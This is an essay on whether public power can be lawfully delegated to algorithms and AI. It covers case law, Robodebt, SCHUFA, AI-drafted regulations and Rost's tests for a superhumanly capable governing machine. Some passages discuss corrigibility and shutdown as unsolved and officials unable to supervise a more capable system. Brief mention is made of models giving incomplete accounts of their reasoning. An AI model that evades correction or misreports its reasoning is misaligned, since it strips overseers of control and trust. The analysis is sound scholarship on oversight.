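Without a saved copy of the agent, the shops may be unable to prove why it placed a particular order. They would do better to sue over a human decision that left evidence, such as the developer's decision to accept commissions or to let the agent change without keeping its earlier versions.

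## Whether public power can be delegated to a machine

An official needs permission to let software decide who receives home care, whereas the bicycle shops could let an AI agent buy their supplies without anyone's permission. The official's power belongs to the public, and a legislature sets the terms on which the official holds it.

### The chain from voters to officials

Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives a department a task, the head of the department assigns it to staff, and an official decides whether a particular person gets a pension. The official answers for that decision to a superior, the head of the department answers to the legislature, and the legislators answer to the voters.

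Software at the bottom of the chain of delegation can receive instructions. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, even suggests that algorithms' mathematical properties might make them "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than people. An official may be lazy, prejudiced or opposed to the policy, while a formula gives the same result to everyone who enters the same data. Using software mostly weakens the explanations that pass back up the chain. A committee learns little by questioning a program, and nobody can demote it. The official can blame the software, and the manager who bought it can blame the contractor, who never took an oath of office or stood for election.

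Some countries limit automated decisions by law. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal rule permits it and an official would have had no discretion. This can include a tax bill that follows from agreed figures, but not a decision on whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

Requiring a human mental process behind every decision can also hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a system that produced a standard letter. The letter told a taxpayer that about A$839,000 would settle his debt, interest included, and he paid it. The tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the tax office did not have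 to honour it.

### What Cuéllar feared

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, used the word "cyberdelegation" for reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. He explained his concerns in a book chapter, *Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State*, and summarised them in *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (The Regulatory Review, 2016).

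His main concern is the choice of goals. Nearly everyone wants safe food at a reasonable cost, but software that decides which importers to inspect needs much more exact instructions, and people who share the general aim disagree about the details. The program has to settle these political trade-offs, even if nobody notices.

A single number in a program can decide an important question of policy. Suppose software estimates that an applicant is 70 percent likely to be entitled to a benefit. If the agency treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, it should pay anyone above 50 percent. If it treats a wrongful payment as four times as bad, it should pay only those above 80 percent, and so refuse this applicant, who is probably entitled. Few statutes would specify this threshold, so a programmer may end up choosing it.

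Cuéllar also doubted that governments should remove every human bias. People give more weight to one person's story than to a table of statistics, which isn't strictly rational but may be part of empathy. He also worried about security. An environmental agency that monitors factories by computer might reduce pollution but also give hackers a way into the regulatory process. Finally, he thought democratic government depends on reasons that the public can understand and reject, and importers would want such reasons if the software kept choosing their warehouses.

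Cuéllar expected these choices to be hard to undo. Once an agency relies on software to assess specialised drugs, for example, its own experts may leave or lose their skills, and rebuilding that expertise would be expensive. Losing it is a more serious problem than a bad algorithm, because an agency without experts may not be able to tell that the algorithm is bad.

### The case that existing law is enough

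Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that American agencies can use machine learning under existing law. Of the doctrines they consider, delegation, due process and reason-giving matter most here.

Congress may not give away its power to legislate, but it may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this rule only twice, both times in 1935, and has accepted guidance as vague as "the public interest". Coglianese and Lehr note that machine learning requires an objective function, a mathematical statement of what the system should maximise. They argue that if "the public interest" is clear enough to satisfy the rule, a goal precise enough for a computer is too.

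Delegation to private companies is more suspect. In 1936 the Supreme Court called it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because companies with interests of their own would be regulating their competitors. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no self-interest, that officials choose its goal, and that they can reject its output or switch it off. They compare it to a food inspector's thermometer, a tool to which the agency delegates no power.

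Due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something such as a benefit. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. An accurate algorithm could do well on the last two. Coglianese and Lehr collected the error rates that judges had considered:

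| Error rate | How judges described it |
|---|---|
| 3.3 percent | Low enough to do without a hearing before benefits stop (*Mathews*) |
| 4.4 percent | Acceptable, although the private interests were significant |
| 11.67 percent | High |
| 18.96 percent | Slight |
| About 50 percent | A substantial risk |
| 74.6 percent | Unacceptably high |

The middle of the table shows that there is no fixed threshold. Most of these figures also come from appeals, so they leave out people who never appeal. If an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 of 100,000 applicants and a third of them appeal and win, the reversal rate is 3.3 percent, but the true error rate is 10 percent. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge this and concede that few applicants could cross-examine an algorithm without expert help.

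Agencies must also explain their decisions. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court asks whether an agency considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice. Coglianese and Lehr expect an agency to pass this test if it discloses its algorithm's goal, data and method, because judges usually defer to agencies on complicated science.

Their argument is convincing for the systems they describe, which predict something narrow and pursue a goal that officials have specified. It is less convincing for a general-purpose language model. The company that trained the model decided what to reward, often long before any agency used it, and the agency adds only written instructions. The objection about private self-interest then applies again, because the company may have an interest in the rules its model helps to write.

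### What the Supreme Court has changed since

Statutes usually give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator". Coglianese and Lehr argued that such an official could lawfully rely on a machine, based partly on *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves whether a statute that gives a power to an official allows the official's software to exercise it.

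Courts still defer to agencies on technical questions, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). But in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not explained whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. An agency that could not tell a court how its model's answer would change with different inputs would be open to a similar legal challenge.

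The most useful precedent does not involve a computer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the justices considered a fund that pays for phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, among others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms carriers contribute, and a private nonprofit company works out most of the figures:

1. The company projects the fund's expenses for the next quarter and adds up the carriers' expected revenues.
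2. The FCC reviews these figures, corrects them if necessary, and divides expenses by revenues. The result for early 2022 was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting revenue of 1 million dollars owed 252,000.
3. The FCC publishes the percentage and has 14 days to change it. After that, the law treats it as approved.

The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, and that the company only made recommendations to an agency that appointed its board, approved its budget and made the final decisions. The majority also rejected a lower court's theory that two lawful delegations, from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company, could be unlawful when combined.

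The decision supports Coglianese and Lehr. If a private company may calculate a charge worth billions, software in the same subordinate position should be acceptable too, and length alone does not make a chain of delegation unconstitutional. But the FCC has to check only one percentage every three months. If software decided 14,000 benefit claims a fortnight and each decision became final after 14 days, officials would have to review 1,000 a day. The Court had no reason to consider whether giving officials the final say is enough when they don't have time to review the decisions.

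The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that opponents of broad executive powers may do better by arguing over the meaning of a statute than by invoking the Constitution. After *Loper Bright*, this is probably also good advice for someone challenging a machine's decision. The comment also describes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's objection that the heads of independent agencies exercise great power although the president cannot freely dismiss them. His objection would apply with more force to a machine that no elected official could control in practice.

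### Formulas that harmed people

Courts have already dealt with several automated public decisions, and their legal grounds were mostly old ones.

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so teachers could not check whether their scores were right. In 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected the claim that the method was irrational but allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He thought the proper remedy for such secrecy was to drop the policy and let SAS keep its secrets. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling shows the risk for agencies that disclose a system's goal but let the contractor keep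 its method secret, which Coglianese and Lehr thought agencies could sometimes do.

In Arkansas, nurses used to judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From 2016 the state used a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order against the formula because the department had not properly told the public that it was replacing the nurses' judgment. The lawsuits also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.

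The legal argument in the Arkansas case was that the state had made a rule without proper notice, and the same argument could apply widely. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* uses the term "invisible policymaking" for design choices that settle many cases at once, and argues that some of them may need to go through formal rulemaking. It calls the question urgent because the Social Security Administration is introducing new automated tools across the agency.

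The largest failure was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what a person had earned over a longer period, often a year, so the scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone had no income for 13 fortnights and claimed benefits, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme treated the person as having hidden earnings while on benefits and demanded repayment of money the person did not owe.

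Officials used to check about 20,000 cases a year. Automation raised this to about 20,000 a week, and people had to find old payslips to disprove a debt. In November 2019 the government conceded in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. According to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

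None of these systems learned from data as it operated. Robodebt relied on division, Arkansas on fixed thresholds and Houston on a complicated but fixed statistical model. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes, is also fixed. Critics of AI often cite it, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a simple statistical model. The failures of these systems show that officials may trust a computer's answer even when the method is simple enough to check by hand. They are not evidence that learning machines make bad officials. A learning system could be more accurate than any of these, but a mistake in a fixed formula is far easier to find once a lawyer has obtained the formula.

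### When a recommendation is really the decision

Governments often reply that software only advises and a person decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that argument in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

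European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions. In a case brought by a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA scored her, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it would not have known how the score was calculated.

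SCHUFA is a private company, but the same law covers public authorities. If a benefits officer almost always follows a risk score, the decision may therefore count as automated. A European legislature can still authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so the ruling does not forbid delegation to a machine, but it does make it harder for an authority to delegate without acknowledging it. The judges did not say how often a person must disagree with the score before the decision counts as human.

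### A virtual minister and rules drafted by AI

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's website, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. But the president's decree gave Rama responsibility for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella was less novel legally than the announcement suggested. By the end of the year, anti-corruption prosecutors had placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, people who can change a program that awards contracts can corrupt its decisions.

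American agencies have given AI a less visible but more important role in making rules. The Trump administration set a goal of eliminating half of all federal rules by January 2026. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* recounts that in the summer of 2025, staff of the administration's Department of Government Efficiency showed the housing department SweetREX, an AI tool created by a third-year economics student. The deadline passed without cuts close to that scale. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the transportation department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which officials were told could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing.

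An official who reads, corrects and signs a draft has not delegated the decision, whoever wrote the draft. The legal danger is that the agency's stated reasons may be inadequate or untrue. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not justified it. Agencies must also give their true reasons, not an explanation invented afterwards, as Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any repeal in minutes, and models' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete. If an official accepts an AI tool's list of rules to abolish and then asks another tool to justify it, the published reasons may look excellent even though they were never anyone's reasons for the repeals.

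### Rulers who understand more than the ruled

All these systems were easier to understand than the people who ran them. Rost instead considers a machine far more capable than any human institution, and argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. John Rawls holds that citizens must be able to assess the reasons for political power, and Philip Pettit that they must be able to contest it. Joseph Raz thinks people may accept an authority whose reasoning they can't follow, but only if they can judge its record.

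Rost imagines a generous version of such a machine. It tries to do its job, has power over only one field, can in law be overruled, and needs regular renewal of its mandate. He then applies six tests of an authority:

| Test | What it requires | Rost's result for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Others can inspect it, question it and impose consequences | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
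| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its power, even if it means well | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, because it does everything better and its remit keeps growing; better institutions might help |
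| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, because everything depends on one machine; better institutions might help |

He adds that the safeguards would fail together. Even if a central bank explains itself poorly, a legislature can still replace its governor. If three independent checks each miss one bad decision in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if every check depends on the same people understanding the same machine, all three may miss the same one in ten.

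Critics could object that Rost guarantees the result by testing an incomprehensible machine against theories that require comprehension. He replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superior machine could ever pass.

A better objection is that people can often check an answer they could never have found. A machine might design a school bus timetable by a method nobody can follow, and parents could still see whether every child arrives on time. Rost assumes the machine would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people understand, but it might keep much of that advantage by producing results people can verify. He comes close to this point when he suggests restricting such a machine to fields where people can judge outcomes. That restriction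 would exclude many of the most serious uses of public power, such as sentencing, where people disagree about what a good outcome is.

### Whether officials can stay answerable

Defenders of delegation can reply that none of this matters if a human official can refuse, explain and reverse the machine's output. Administrative law offers some support. Caputo observes that legislatures and courts already use limits and procedures to oversee agencies that know more than they do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court took a similar approach and let judges consult COMPAS risk scores that came with written warnings, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence.

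At the SEC, the American financial regulator, algorithms search companies' filings and market data for signs of insider trading, and an official then decides whether to investigate further (Bell, 2021). The official can reject a flag simply by closing the file. A mistaken flag wastes some time, but the people under investigation can still defend themselves before anyone punishes them.

This reply is good for current systems, but only if officials have each of the three powers in practice. They can refuse a recommendation only if they have time to review it, enough knowledge to disagree, and no reason to fear blame for overruling the machine. They can explain a decision only if they can connect it to the statute, and a score alone is not enough for that. They can reverse a decision only while the agency still employs people who could do the work without the machine, and some harm, such as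 months without care, cannot be reversed. An agency could test its controls by secretly adding 100 wrong recommendations to the officials' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The count would show whether they are supervising the machine (if they catch 90, for example) or only approving what it recommends (if they catch five).

Robodebt shows that the powers to explain and to refuse are useless if nobody wants to use them. Australian officials could have explained the calculation in a sentence and stopped it in a day. With Rost's machine, even conscientious officials would be unable to explain its decisions and would have to guess whether to refuse them. The reply therefore justifies giving machines work that officials can still evaluate, but not giving them power because they understand more than anyone who could evaluate them.

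### Why private-law remedies transfer poorly

A person harmed by a government's machine probably cannot rely on the rules that apply to companies. Jake Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada because its chatbot gave him wrong advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired American welder lost six months of disability payments because he relied on a government employee's wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court denied him the money because officials cannot spend public funds that Congress has not authorised. The same mistake by a government chatbot would presumably not bind the government either. Apparent authority also generally does not bind the United States.

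Governments are also immune from some lawsuits. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' carelessness, but not over decisions that involve policy discretion, and an agency can argue that buying and configuring software was such a decision. The Act does not allow strict liability, and only Congress could change that. In Australia, the government denied that it had owed Robodebt's victims a duty of care. It settled in 2020 for refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a royal commission had exposed what officials knew.

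Damages deter a government less than a company, because a government pays from taxes, some of which come from the people it harmed. A disabled person in Arkansas also can't apply to another state government the way a passenger who distrusts Air Canada's chatbot can book with another airline. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), the British judge Philip Sales warns that individual rights will not be enough if citizens know too little about these systems to use those rights.

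Public law has a better remedy, which is to annul the decision or the whole scheme. The teachers in Houston and the patients in Arkansas did not have to prove carelessness or wait for a court to value a lost hour of care. But somebody has to bring the case, and governments can avoid a ruling by giving way to the few who do. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member found that Robodebt's method had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, the decision stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

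Sales would therefore create a commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists, with access to secret code, to examine important systems before and after governments introduce them. It would need the power to publish its findings. Australian officials received internal legal advice in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging people's incomes in this way would be unlawful.
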